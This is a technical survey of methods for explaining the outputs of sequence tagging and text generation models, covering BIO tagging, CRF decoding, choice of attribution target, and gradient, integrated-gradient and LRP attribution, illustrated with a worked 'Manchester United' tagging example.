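# Explaining the decisions of sequence tagging and text generation models: methods and toolkits

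## What do tagging and text generation models decide, and what counts as explaining a decision?

Sequence tagging models give a label, or tag, to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They are used to mark names in news reports or treatments in medical abstracts. Text generation models produce a text one token at a time, and are used to translate, summarise and answer questions. Both are now mostly neural networks with many millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading those parameters why a model produced a particular tag or word. Researchers in natural language processing therefore try to explain single outputs, either by scoring how much each part of the input contributed or by finding the training examples that influenced the output.

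Much of this research developed around classifiers, which make one decision per text, such as whether a film review is favourable. A tagger or a generator makes many decisions per text, and each can depend on the others. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a software toolkit for generation models, remarked that the field had largely overlooked generation.

### Tags and spans

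Named entity recognition (NER), a common tagging task, marks the names in a text and gives each a type. Much of the work uses four types: person (PER), location (LOC), organisation (ORG) and miscellaneous (MISC). Names often cover several tokens. A run of adjacent tokens treated as one unit is a span, and the BIO scheme (beginning, inside, outside) turns spans into tags on single tokens. Tjong Kim Sang's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task*, which describes an NER competition, set out the form of the scheme now in general use. B-ORG marks the first word of an organisation's name, I-ORG marks each later word in the name, and O marks words outside any name.

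| Token | Manchester | United | beat | Arsenal | in | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tag | B-ORG | I-ORG | O | B-ORG | O | B-LOC |
| Output of a faulty model | B-LOC | I-LOC | O | B-ORG | O | B-LOC |

The example sentence is invented, but the error is based on a real one. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used NER dataset in which annotators tended to label city names inside football club names as locations. Taggers trained on the data then make the same mistake on new text. The paper's example is "Manchester United".

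What a tag means depends on the scheme. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* describes an older variant in which B- appears only where two names of the same type are adjacent, so both words of "Manchester United" would be tagged I-ORG. The question "why B-ORG?" is therefore partly about where a name begins under the 2002 scheme, but it rarely arises under the 2003 one. The model produces a separate tag for each word, but Tjong Kim Sang's competition counted a name as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so a system that tagged "Manchester" as ORG and "United" as O got no credit for it. A person who asks about an error will usually have the whole span in mind too.

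### From tokens to tags

Neural taggers begin with an encoder, a network that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) reflecting the token and its surroundings. *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2016) ran one recurrent network over the sentence from left to right and another from right to left, then joined the two vectors at each word. Jain and colleagues used a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. With either encoder, the vector for "United" carries information about "Manchester" and "beat". Another layer converts each vector into one score per tag, called an emission score.

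The simplest output layer independently picks the tag with the highest emission score at each token. Lample and colleagues called this surprisingly effective for simple tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. NER is harder because BIO tags must follow rules, such as I-PER not following B-LOC, and independent choices can break them. Developers still use the approach. *The Million-Label NER* (2026), on a version of the GLiNER model, describes a layer that scores each word separately as the start, end or inside of a name. A later step keeps a span only if the start, the end and every word between them pass a threshold. So even with independent scores, whether the model outputs a name depends on the scores at several tokens.

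A linear-chain conditional random field (CRF) scores whole tag sequences. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, give the motive with a pair of names: "New York" is a location, but "New York Times" is an organisation, so neighbouring tags ought to bear on one another. In the form that sits on top of a neural encoder, the score of a tag sequence y for a sentence x is the sum of its emission scores E and its transition scores A, where a transition score rates one tag following another:

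s(x, y) = Σₜ E(t, yₜ) + Σₜ A(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)

Artificial start and end tags supply the transitions at the edges of the sentence. To get a probability, the model exponentiates the score and divides by the total over all possible tag sequences:

p(y | x) = exp s(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp s(x, y′) over every sequence y′

Training raises the probability of the correct sequences. Lample and colleagues let the total Z(x) include sequences that violate the BIO grammar, so their model has to learn low scores for those sequences. Their model also uses the same transition table for every sentence, whereas Sutton and McCallum's general definition allows a transition score to depend on the words.

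Four entity types make nine BIO tags, and a sentence of six tokens then has 9⁶ = 531,441 possible tag sequences. The Viterbi algorithm finds the highest-scoring one without listing them. It moves from left to right and stores, for each tag j at each position t, the best score of any sequence ending there:

V(t, j) = E(t, j) + maxᵢ [V(t−1, i) + A(i, j)]

It also stores which previous tag i gave the maximum. After the last token, it takes the best final tag and follows the stored choices back to the start. Each new token requires 81 comparisons in this case.

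A small calculation shows what the transitions do. Suppose that "Manchester" has emission scores of 4 for B-LOC and 2 for B-ORG, and that "United" has 1 for I-LOC and 2 for I-ORG. Staying within a type adds 1 to the total score, and switching type subtracts 4. If we ignore the other tags and keep the rest of the sentence fixed, there are four candidate tag sequences.

| Manchester | United | Emission scores | Transition score | Total | Probability |
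|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-LOC | I-LOC | 4 + 1 | +1 | 6 | 72.1% |
| B-ORG | I-ORG | 2 + 2 | +1 | 5 | 26.5% |
| B-LOC | I-ORG | 4 + 2 | −4 | 2 | 1.3% |
| B-ORG | I-LOC | 2 + 1 | −4 | −1 | 0.1% |

Choosing each tag independently would give B-LOC and I-ORG, an illegal pair. Viterbi decoding returns B-LOC and I-LOC, although the emission score at "United" is higher for I-ORG. If the B-LOC score of "Manchester" is lowered from 4 to 2, the LOC reading drops to 4 while the ORG reading stays at 5, so both tags switch to ORG even though the scores at "United" haven't changed. A word can thus affect a neighbour's tag through both the encoder and the transition scores. Viterbi decoding returns only the winning sequence, not the 26.5% probability of the correct reading.

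Instead of tagging each token, span classifiers list every run of tokens as a candidate name, 21 of them in the six-token sentence, and score each candidate for each entity type and for an extra label meaning "no entity". Candidates can overlap, so the system described in *CLaC at SemEval-2023 Task 2* (2023) drops any predicted name that lies wholly inside another and picks at random between two that partly overlap. In *SpanNER*, Fu, Huang and Liu (2021) saw the field shifting from tagging to span prediction and treated the strengths of the two as complementary. *Decoding Text Spans for Efficient and Accurate Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) says that span classifiers give consistently better results, especially on names nested inside other names. Span classifiers are useful for explanation because they give "Manchester United" its own score, but a span's score alone does not determine the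 output. The CLaC system would drop a LOC prediction for "Manchester" alone if it also predicted the longer span as a name, however high the shorter one had scored.

### Generating one token at a time

A text generation model computes, at each step, a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the given text, such as a prompt or a sentence to translate, and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens produced so far. A decoding rule picks one token, often the most probable one, and the model runs again with that token added to its input. Models that take their own outputs as input in this way are called autoregressive. The probability of the whole generated text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked at each step.

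Sarti and colleagues give an example from machine translation. The model M2M-100 translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which makes the teacher a man. The model gave the five words probabilities of 0.69, 0.28, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.29, which multiply to about 0.013. The masculine noun "leraar" had a probability of only 0.28, but once chosen, it became input for every later word, including "zijn" (his, 0.65). An explanation of why the model wrote "zijn" therefore has to consider "leraar" as well as the English sentence.

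In a CRF, Viterbi decoding chooses all the tags together, so strong evidence at a late token can change an early tag. Plain step-by-step generation, however, never revises a token, so each output token can influence only later ones. Some decoding rules also draw the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. An explanation can then account for a token's probability, but not for the outcome of the random draw.

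### Two questions about one error

When a model wrongly tags "Manchester United" as a location (LOC), the error can be explained by the input or by the training data. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the tag. "Manchester" might score high, or "London" at the other end of the sentence. Example-based explanation identifies the training examples the model learned the error from. These might include a report in which an annotator had marked the city in another club's name as LOC.

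In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare these two approaches, calling the second data attribution. Feature attribution studies the trained model in use, while data attribution traces an output back to training. They add a third family, which scores internal components such as neurons. They argue that all three use much the same techniques and differ mainly in what they score. That difference still matters considerably to the person with the faulty tagger. A high score for "Manchester" suggests that the model relies on city names but doesn't explain why. If data attribution identifies a mislabelled training sentence, that person can correct it before training the model again.

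Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes a classifier's feature attribution as a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ), with one score for each of the n input tokens, all for a single prediction. Taggers and generators need a list for each output token, because the words that matter for one part of the output may not matter for another. "London" may matter a lot for its own tag and not at all for the tag of "Arsenal". Six tags over six tokens therefore need six lists, or 36 scores. In generation, the lists grow with the text because earlier outputs become inputs. "Zijn" needs scores for five English words and three Dutch ones, and the whole translation needs 35 scores. Sarti and colleagues describe the result as a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each generated token. Each list must also refer to a specific number computed by the model.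 In a CRF, this could be a tag's emission score or its probability, and the two can conflict, as they do at "United".

Example-based explanations need the same refinement, for both the training sentence and the test sentence. A training sentence may contain one wrong tag among thirty correct ones, and a test sentence may contain one error among several correctly tagged names. Jain and colleagues argue that a single score linking the two whole sentences is therefore too coarse. The user wants to know which labelled part of the training sentence affects the tags of "Manchester United".

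### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can persuade its readers and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

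Because the scores for "Manchester United" are invented, we can check whether an explanation is faithful, which is seldom possible with real models. The emission scores at "United" favour ORG, but the word was tagged LOC because the score at "Manchester" affected its tag through the transition. It would therefore be plausible but unfaithful to say that the score at "United" favoured LOC because the word looks like part of a country's name, as in "United Kingdom".

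An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation. Sun treats usefulness as a separate property called utility. The difference between usefulness and faithfulness matters most when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation of a bad decision may well look strange to a reader who knows the right answer.

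Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They also prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful or not. Every explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. Researchers have to estimate the degree of faithfulness indirectly, for example by deleting the words an explanation highlights and checking whether the output changes. Six years later, Sun still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests rest on different assumptions.

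## Which number should be explained when tags depend on one another?

Every feature attribution method explains one number that the model computes, called the attribution target. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the score of the predicted class. Structured outputs have no obvious target, which *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021) gives as one reason why researchers had often tested explanations only on classification. The paper's own experiments avoid this problem by examining one decision inside a larger structure. They use parsers, which link each word to the word it depends on, and focus on phrases like "with a telescope" in "I saw the man with a telescope", which can attach to the verb or to the noun.

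Each tag is one decision within a larger structure. A CRF tagger computes several numbers for each tag, and the highest-ranked tag can depend on which number is used.

### A two-word example

This version of the example uses only the words "Manchester" and "United", the tags ORG and LOC, and the new scores below. Here the tagger gets the name right, although the first word looks more like a place.

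| Emission score | LOC | ORG |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester | 2 | 1 |
| United | 0 | 2 |

Two equal tags add a transition score of 1, and two different tags subtract 1. There are four possible sequences.

| Manchester | United | Emission scores | Transition score | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORG | ORG | 1 + 2 | +1 | 4 | 0.570 |
| LOC | LOC | 2 + 0 | +1 | 3 | 0.210 |
| LOC | ORG | 2 + 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.210 |
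| ORG | LOC | 1 + 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.010 |

Viterbi decoding returns ORG for both words. Suppose that a user wants to know why "Manchester" got ORG.

### Five numbers for one tag

The **emission score** at "Manchester" is 1 for ORG and 2 for LOC. A softmax, which exponentiates a token's scores and divides each result by their sum, gives ORG a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 0.269. LOC is the better tag based on emission scores alone.

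The **marginal probability** adds up every sequence that has ORG on "Manchester", whatever the tag on "United". This gives (e⁴ + e⁰) / (e⁴ + e³ + e³ + e⁰) = 0.581. A real sentence has too many sequences to list, so Sutton and McCallum compute marginals with the forward-backward algorithm, which uses the same recursion as Viterbi decoding but with sums in place of maxima. The forward pass stores α(t, j), the summed exponentiated scores of all partial sequences that end in tag j at token t. The backward pass stores β(t, j), the same sum over all ways of continuing from there. The marginal is then

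p(yₜ = j | x) = α(t, j) β(t, j) / Z(x)

The **probability given the other tags** is calculated with ORG fixed on "United", so it depends only on the two sequences that contain that tag: e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³) = 0.731. Sutton and McCallum describe its use in Gibbs sampling, which redraws one tag at a time while holding the rest fixed. Jain and colleagues derive a short formula for it in a linear-chain CRF. The formula contains only the token's own emission scores and the transitions to the tags on either side, because everything else cancels, including the neighbours' emission scores.

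The **joint probability** of ORG on both words is 0.570. For generated text, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses the equivalent quantity, summing the log-probabilities of all the output tokens to get one target for a whole answer. Splitting a CRF's joint probability into left-to-right terms like these takes further computation.

The **log-odds** between two tags are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the marginals of ORG and LOC at "Manchester", they are 0.325. The value is positive when ORG is more probable and negative when LOC is. Attributing this number gives a contrastive attribution.

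These targets differ because of the transitions. If a tagger picks each tag independently, the softmax of the emission scores, the marginal and the probability given the other tags are all the same number, and the joint probability is their product over the sentence. The entity-tagging models in *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for document-understanding models, output a separate distribution for each token, so the target for each word can simply be the probability of the predicted label at the word's first subword token.

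Because models often split a rare word into pieces, even a word's emission score involves a choice about how to use those pieces. Jain and colleagues average the vectors of a word's pieces before scoring its tags, so every piece of "Manchester" contributes directly to the word's emission score in their tagger.

### Why the tag itself is a poor target

Many attribution methods cannot usefully explain the model's output tag directly, because they need a gradient, which is the rate at which a number changes when the input changes slightly. Suppose that we vary only the ORG score at "United". The model tags both words ORG as long as this score stays above 1, so lowering it from 2 to 1.1 does not change the output. Just below 1, both tags switch to LOC. If we write ORG as 1 and LOC as 0, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the switch, where it does not exist, so a gradient method would give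 every word a score of zero.

Probabilities change smoothly, so they have gradients. This includes marginals, because the forward-backward algorithm computes them from sums and products of exponentials. But a marginal can disagree with the decoder. With the ORG score at "United" set to 1.2, Viterbi decoding still returns ORG for both words, by 3.2 to 3, yet the marginal probability of ORG at "Manchester" is only 0.467, because LOC collects probability from two fairly strong sequences and ORG from only one. Explaining the marginal would then show why it favors LOC, although the decoder returned ORG. To avoid this, one can explain the gap between the scores of the best sequence with ORG on "Manchester" and the best sequence with LOC there. This gap, which is 4 − 3 = 1 in the original example, changes sign exactly when the decoded tag changes.

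### What an emission score leaves out

The next table shows what happens to each number when the ORG score at "United" falls from 2 to 0.5 and all other scores stay the same.

| Number for ORG at "Manchester" | ORG score at "United" is 2 | ORG score at "United" is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax of emission scores | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Marginal probability | 0.581 | 0.349 |
| Probability given ORG on "United" | 0.731 | 0.731 |
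| Joint probability of ORG on both words | 0.570 | 0.323 |
| Marginal log-odds of ORG over LOC | 0.325 | −0.623 |
| Decoded tag | ORG | LOC |

The tag on "Manchester" switches to LOC, but the emission scores there do not move. No explanation of those scores, however accurate, could show that the CRF's use of "United" decided the tag. The marginal log-odds make the omission easy to measure, because they split exactly into two terms:

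(1 − 2) + ln[(e³ + e⁻¹) / (e¹ + e¹)] = −1 + 1.325 = 0.325

The −1 comes from the emission scores at "Manchester" and favours LOC. The 1.325 is the effect of "United" on "Manchester" through the transitions, and it is large enough to outweigh the −1.

The probability given the other tags stays at 0.731 for a different reason. It includes the transition from "Manchester" to "United", which is why it is higher for ORG, but it is calculated with the neighbour's tag fixed, so evidence for or against that tag doesn't change it.

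Emission scores also contain amounts that cancel out. If "beat Arsenal" later in the sentence raised both emission scores at "Manchester" by 5, every sequence total would rise by 5 and every probability would stay the same. An explanation of the ORG score alone would still credit those words with 5. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where adding a constant to every raw token score (logit) leaves the probabilities unchanged. In GPT-2, the target token's logit is around −100, so a method whose contributions must add up to that logit ends up explaining an arbitrary offset. The paper's remedy is to subtract the average logit over the vocabulary or to explain the difference between two tokens' logits. For a tagger, explaining the ORG score minus the LOC score also removes the shared amount, but it still omits the effect of the transitions.

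A CRF's output also doesn't determine how a preference divides between emissions and transitions. If we add 3 to the ORG emission score at both words and subtract 3 from every transition into ORG, including the one from the artificial start tag, all four sequence totals stay the same, and so do the probabilities and the decoded tags. But the softmax of the emission scores at "Manchester" now gives ORG 0.881 instead of 0.269. So two taggers that behave identically can have opposite emission preferences for the same word.

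Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, measured a related error in vision models. These networks output raw coordinates, which a fixed decoder turns into a prediction such as the direction of a person's gaze. The decoder keeps the direction of the output vector and discards its length. In artificial test images, one half determined the direction and the other half only the length. Attribution based on the raw coordinates assigned up to 72% of its total to the half that could not affect the prediction. Attribution through the decoder assigned at least 99.96% to the relevant half. Their theory covers smooth decoders, which excludes Viterbi decoding. But a CRF's marginals are smooth functions of the emission scores, so a developer can apply the same remedy by differentiating through the forward-backward algorithm.

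This matters most for tools that read only per-token logits. If such a tool picks the highest-scoring tag at each token, as it should for an independent tagger, it will pick LOC for "Manchester" and explain a tag that the CRF never output. If the user asks for ORG instead, the tool will explain a score that is lower than LOC's. Both explanations leave out the transition scores. *Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining transformers, lets users specify a class for classification or selected output tokens for generation, but neither option describes a number that depends on the scores of several tags at once. One workaround is to wrap the tagger in a function that runs the CRF and returns the marginal for a chosen token, so that the tool treats the tagger as an ordinary classifier.

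In *EXSEQREG*, Güngör, Güngör and Uskudarli (2020) raised a similar objection to an earlier method that explained NER tags token by token. They explain one probability for each name instead. For each entity type, they add the token scores across the name, and then they apply a softmax over the types. In the example, ORG gets 1 + 2 = 3 and LOC gets 2 + 0 = 2, which gives ORG a probability of 0.731. The evidence from "United" therefore counts even for a question about "Manchester". But the formula as written leaves out the transitions and ignores sequences that mix the two types. Leaving out the transitions does little harm here because both pure sequences have the same transition score.

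### Matching the target to the question

A user who asks why the tagger chose ORG rather than LOC for "Manchester" needs the marginal log-odds or, if the marginal and the decoder disagree, the score gap between the best sequence with each tag. The log-odds compare only two tags, so in a tagger with nine tags, a word could shift probability from both ORG and LOC to O, the tag for words outside names, without changing the log-odds. The marginal probability of ORG would fall, so a user who wants to know how certain the model is that "Manchester" belongs to an organisation's name needs that probability instead.

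With only two tags, a simple gradient method ranks the words the same way whether it explains the marginal or its log-odds. The gradient of the marginal is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by p(1 − p), which is the same for every word and about 0.24 in the example. This factor does affect the size of the scores. At a probability of 0.999 it is about 0.001, so explaining the marginal makes every word seem to contribute almost nothing to a near-certain tag. The factor can also change the ranking in methods that compare several versions of the input, because p differs between versions.

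Emission scores are the right target for a developer who wants to examine the encoder's output for a word before the CRF uses it. *Effective Feature Representation for Clinical Text Concept Extraction* (2018) used them to inspect a medical tagger that combined features from a recurrent network with hand-built ones. The recurrent network's features had higher average scores, but the hand-built features always made a substantial contribution. These averages are reasonable evidence about where the CRF's inputs came from, but weaker evidence about the final tags, because the tags also depend on the transitions and averages of raw scores can include offsets that cancel out.

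A tag's probability given the other tags suits someone who already trusts those tags, such as an annotator who has confirmed ORG on "United" and is now checking "Manchester". Jain and colleagues used it to trace part of an output to training data because it isolates the model's loss on that part. It is less suitable when an error may have spread from a neighbouring tag, because it is calculated as if that tag were correct.

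Seyyedsalehi, Soleymani and Rabiee (2022), in *SOInter*, were concerned with exactly this kind of spread. A word may play no direct part in computing one output and still affect it through another, and they argue that existing methods neglect this because they explain a single output and ignore the rest. Their method trains a second network to select the few input features that matter most for one chosen output:

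1. It hides all the features that the network did not select and runs the model again, so every output can change.
2. It puts the original value of the chosen output back among the new outputs.
3. It penalises the selection if this makes the combination less compatible with the remaining input, according to a learned score called an energy.

If the energy were the negative of a CRF's sequence score, the penalty in step 3 would be based on the log-odds between the new and the original tag, given the other new tags. The model can revise the other tags before they are fixed for this comparison. The method can therefore detect the effect of "United" on "Manchester", which the probability given the original tags would not reflect.

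The joint probability covers the entire output. In the two-word example, explaining it is nearly the same as explaining the name. In the full sentence about Manchester United and Arsenal, it would also cover the tags of "Arsenal" and "London", so "London" could get a high score just for making its own tag likely. That would mislead a user who asked about "Manchester United".

Any single target can miss something, even if it accounts for the decoder. Zaqy and Bent tested this by estimating the rotation of objects in photographs, where a prediction can change in several directions at once. They deleted the pixels that each explanation ranked highest and measured how far the prediction turned. It turned by 48.9° on average when the explanation attributed the raw coordinates, and a single number based on the decoded rotation did only slightly better, at 49.2°. Keeping all the directions gave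 63.0°. Similarly, in a tagger with nine tags, the probabilities at one token can change in eight independent ways, so a user with no particular rival tag in mind may need several contrasts.

### How much the encoder already includes

The example takes the emission scores as given, but a neural encoder computes each word's scores from the surrounding words too. *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (2025) describes one such tagger, with a CRF on top of a transformer. In a model like this, "United" can raise the ORG emission score at "Manchester" before the CRF applies any transition scores. An explanation of that emission score can then attribute part of it to "United", and will miss only the effect that "United" has through the CRF.

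The missing part may be small. If the encoder has learned that "Manchester" followed by "United" is a club, the emission scores will favour ORG at both words and the transitions will add little. The missing part may also have the opposite sign to the effect on the emission score. The word "United" could slightly lower the ORG emission score at "Manchester" and still raise the probability of ORG there, because its own high ORG score acts through the transition. An explanation of the emission score would then count "United" as evidence against ORG, even though the word made ORG more probable.

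Zaqy and Bent's experiments also suggest that the gap depends on the network. The share of attribution that fell on the relevant half of the image was initially 63 percentage points lower with raw coordinates than with attribution through the decoder. This gap shrank to 40 points as they mixed more of the relevant information into the part of the network that computed the discarded length. When one network read both halves together, the gap almost vanished for two of the three methods they tried, although they warn that this network also differed in depth and size. A transformer also reads all the words together, but results from images can't establish how large the gap is in a particular tagger.

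A developer can compare the two targets by running the forward-backward algorithm on a set of test sentences and checking the marginal log-odds at each token against the difference between the emission scores. At "Manchester" these are 0.325 and −1, so the emission scores favour the wrong tag. Even where the signs agree, the two targets' word rankings are worth comparing, since different words can support the same tag in each. Results for names should be reported separately from those for other words. Most words in a news report lie outside names and are easy to tag, so an average over all tokens could show close agreement even if the two targets often disagreed on football clubs.

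## What do gradients and attention show about a tag?

Once a user has chosen an attribution target, a feature attribution method divides its value among the parts of the input. Gradient methods do this with derivatives, which a neural network library computes by working backwards from the target through the model. This usually takes less computation than removing words and running the model again each time.

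The target is the marginal log-odds of ORG over LOC at "Manchester" in the two-word example, which came to 0.325. "Manchester" has emission scores of 2 for LOC and 1 for ORG, and "United" has 0 for LOC and 2 for ORG. For now, we treat these four emission scores as the input and leave out the encoder that computes them.

### Gradient and input times gradient

The plain gradient of a target F is the list of its rates of change, ∂F/∂xᵢ, one for each input value xᵢ. A small increase in the ORG score at "Manchester" raises the log-odds by the same amount, and a small increase in the LOC score lowers them by as much, so the two gradients are +1 and −1. At "United" they are +0.482 for ORG and −0.482 for LOC.

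*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gets one score per word by adding up either the absolute values or the squares of the word's gradients. With absolute values, "Manchester" gets 2 and "United" gets 0.964. These scores measure how sensitive the log-odds are to each word's emission scores, and they have no sign. "Manchester" would still get 2 if its emission scores strongly favoured ORG.

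Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the present value of the input and adds the products for each word:

- "Manchester": 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1
- "United": 2 × 0.482 + 0 × (−0.482) = 0.964

The signs are now right, since the emission scores at "Manchester" favour LOC. But the two scores add up to −0.036, which suggests that the evidence slightly favours LOC, even though the log-odds of 0.325 favour ORG.

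### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which measures contributions against a baseline input x′ and averages the gradient over all the points between the baseline and the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program moves from the baseline to the input in small equal steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the results and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the change in the target:

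Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

If all four emission scores are zero, neither tag has an advantage and the log-odds are 0. With this baseline, "Manchester" gets −1.0 and "United" gets +1.325, and the two add up to 0.325. "Manchester" gets the same score as before because its emission scores enter the log-odds linearly, so their gradients never change. The gradient for the ORG score at "United" falls along the way:

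| Fraction of the way from baseline to input | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for the ORG score at "United" | 0.762 | 0.742 | 0.684 | 0.593 | 0.482 |

The average gradient over the whole path is 0.6625, and 2 × 0.6625 = 1.325. Input times gradient uses only the last gradient, 0.482, so it attributes too little to "United".

The gradient falls because the transition scores limit how much "United" can add to the log-odds at "Manchester". Two equal tags score 2 more than two different ones, so the limit is 2. As the contribution of "United" approaches 2, further increases in its ORG score have less and less effect. If that score were 10, integrated gradients would give "United" 2.0, and input times gradient would give it 0.003. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) calls this flattening saturation and gives it as the main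 reason for averaging over a path. A tagger that assigns a tag a probability close to 1 may well be saturated.

The scores also depend on the number of steps. If the program evaluates the gradient at the end of each step, a single step gives "United" 0.964, the same score as input times gradient. Two steps give 1.166, four give 1.250 and fifty give 1.319. Because of completeness, the user can check the result by comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in the target. Sarti and colleagues set the number of steps so that the difference stayed below 0.05. The user cannot tell from this check whether the method divided the total correctly between the words, since scores of −5 and +5.325 would also pass.

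### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but it needs no path between them. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as attributing differences in activations, the values inside the network, to individual inputs. DeepLIFT runs the model on both the input and the baseline and records every activation. Where a nonlinear step turns z into y, its basic rule replaces the derivative with the ratio of their changes from the baseline, (y − y′)/(z − z′). It then multiplies these ratios back through the network as it would derivatives. If we treat the effect of "United" as one nonlinear step, the ratio is 1.325/2 = 0.6625 and the word gets 1.325, the same as with integrated gradients. In a deep network the two methods can disagree, because DeepLIFT takes a ratio at every step, while integrated gradients averages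 the whole network's gradients over the path.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target as a quantity of "relevance" at the output and passes it down one layer at a time, keeping the total the same. In a linear layer with inputs zᵢ, weights wᵢⱼ and outputs zⱼ, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] Rⱼ

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose the ORG score of 2 at "United" is the sum of 1.5 from the word's own vector and 0.5 that the encoder brought over from "Manchester". If the score has a relevance of 1.325, 0.994 goes to "United" and 0.331 to "Manchester". So part of what looked like the contribution of "United" in the emission scores comes from the word "Manchester".

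In two transformer operations, input-times-gradient scores don't add up to the operation's output. The first is in the attention head, which multiplies an attention weight by a value from another token. If the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product is 2, but input times gradient assigns 2 to the weight and another 2 to the value, for a total of 4. The second is in the normalisation layer, which divides its inputs by their standard deviation. Doubling all the inputs leaves the output almost unchanged, so their scores add up to about zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) corrects both problems by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass, so the value in the example gets the whole score of 2.

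An explanation that treats attention weights as constant leaves out why a word attracted attention. AttnLRP, a 2024 variant, therefore splits the relevance of a product equally between the weight and the value, giving 1 to each, and passes the weight's share back to the vectors that determined it. Arras and colleagues point out that the total relevance is then no longer exactly preserved at the softmax that produces the weights. They also prove that running input times gradient on a slightly modified model with the same outputs gives the LRP and AttnLRP scores.

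These rules cover the encoder. A CRF adds the forward-backward algorithm, and using input times gradient for that step would give the sum of −0.036 again. It would be safer to compute the shares of the emission scores with integrated gradients and then pass them down through the encoder with LRP.

Arras and colleagues tested the methods on a task somewhat like tagging, choosing between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the two verb forms' logits in sentences that the models got right, and checked whether the grammatical subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. Their dataset has 29,000 sentences from real text.

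| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Input times gradient | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| LRP, constant attention | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Input times gradient did little or no better than chance on the two generation models. On BERT, the kind of encoder many taggers use, the plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the methods ranked differently across model families, so their results give little basis for predicting the ranking on a tagger. The test also assumes that the models relied on the subject, but they might have used another cue that happened to agree with it.

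Several later papers extend LRP. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier versions passed no relevance to positional encodings, the part of a transformer's input or attention that represents word order. It adds rules for them and reports better results than AttnLRP on text classifiers and on Llama 3. Taggers seem a natural place to try these rules, since B-ORG and I-ORG differ only in where a word stands in a name. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the computation graph that the neural network library already builds, instead of on layers with hand-written rules. This might make it easier to include a CRF. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sends the vector of the answer token backwards through the model and reports higher faithfulness than its competitors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Still, users may not need the newest variant, since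 *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of language model errors, found that AttnLRP and a version of LRP with constant attention performed about equally well.

### What is a neutral input?

A black picture is a reasonable baseline for an image, but text has no obvious equivalent. The options listed in Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, are embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) set to zero, padding tokens, mask tokens, the average embedding and random text. According to the notes, the choice can change the scores dramatically. *Zero-shot Code-Mixed Offensive Span Identification through Rationale Extraction* (2022) applies integrated gradients to a sentence classifier to locate offensive phrases, and its baseline keeps only the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

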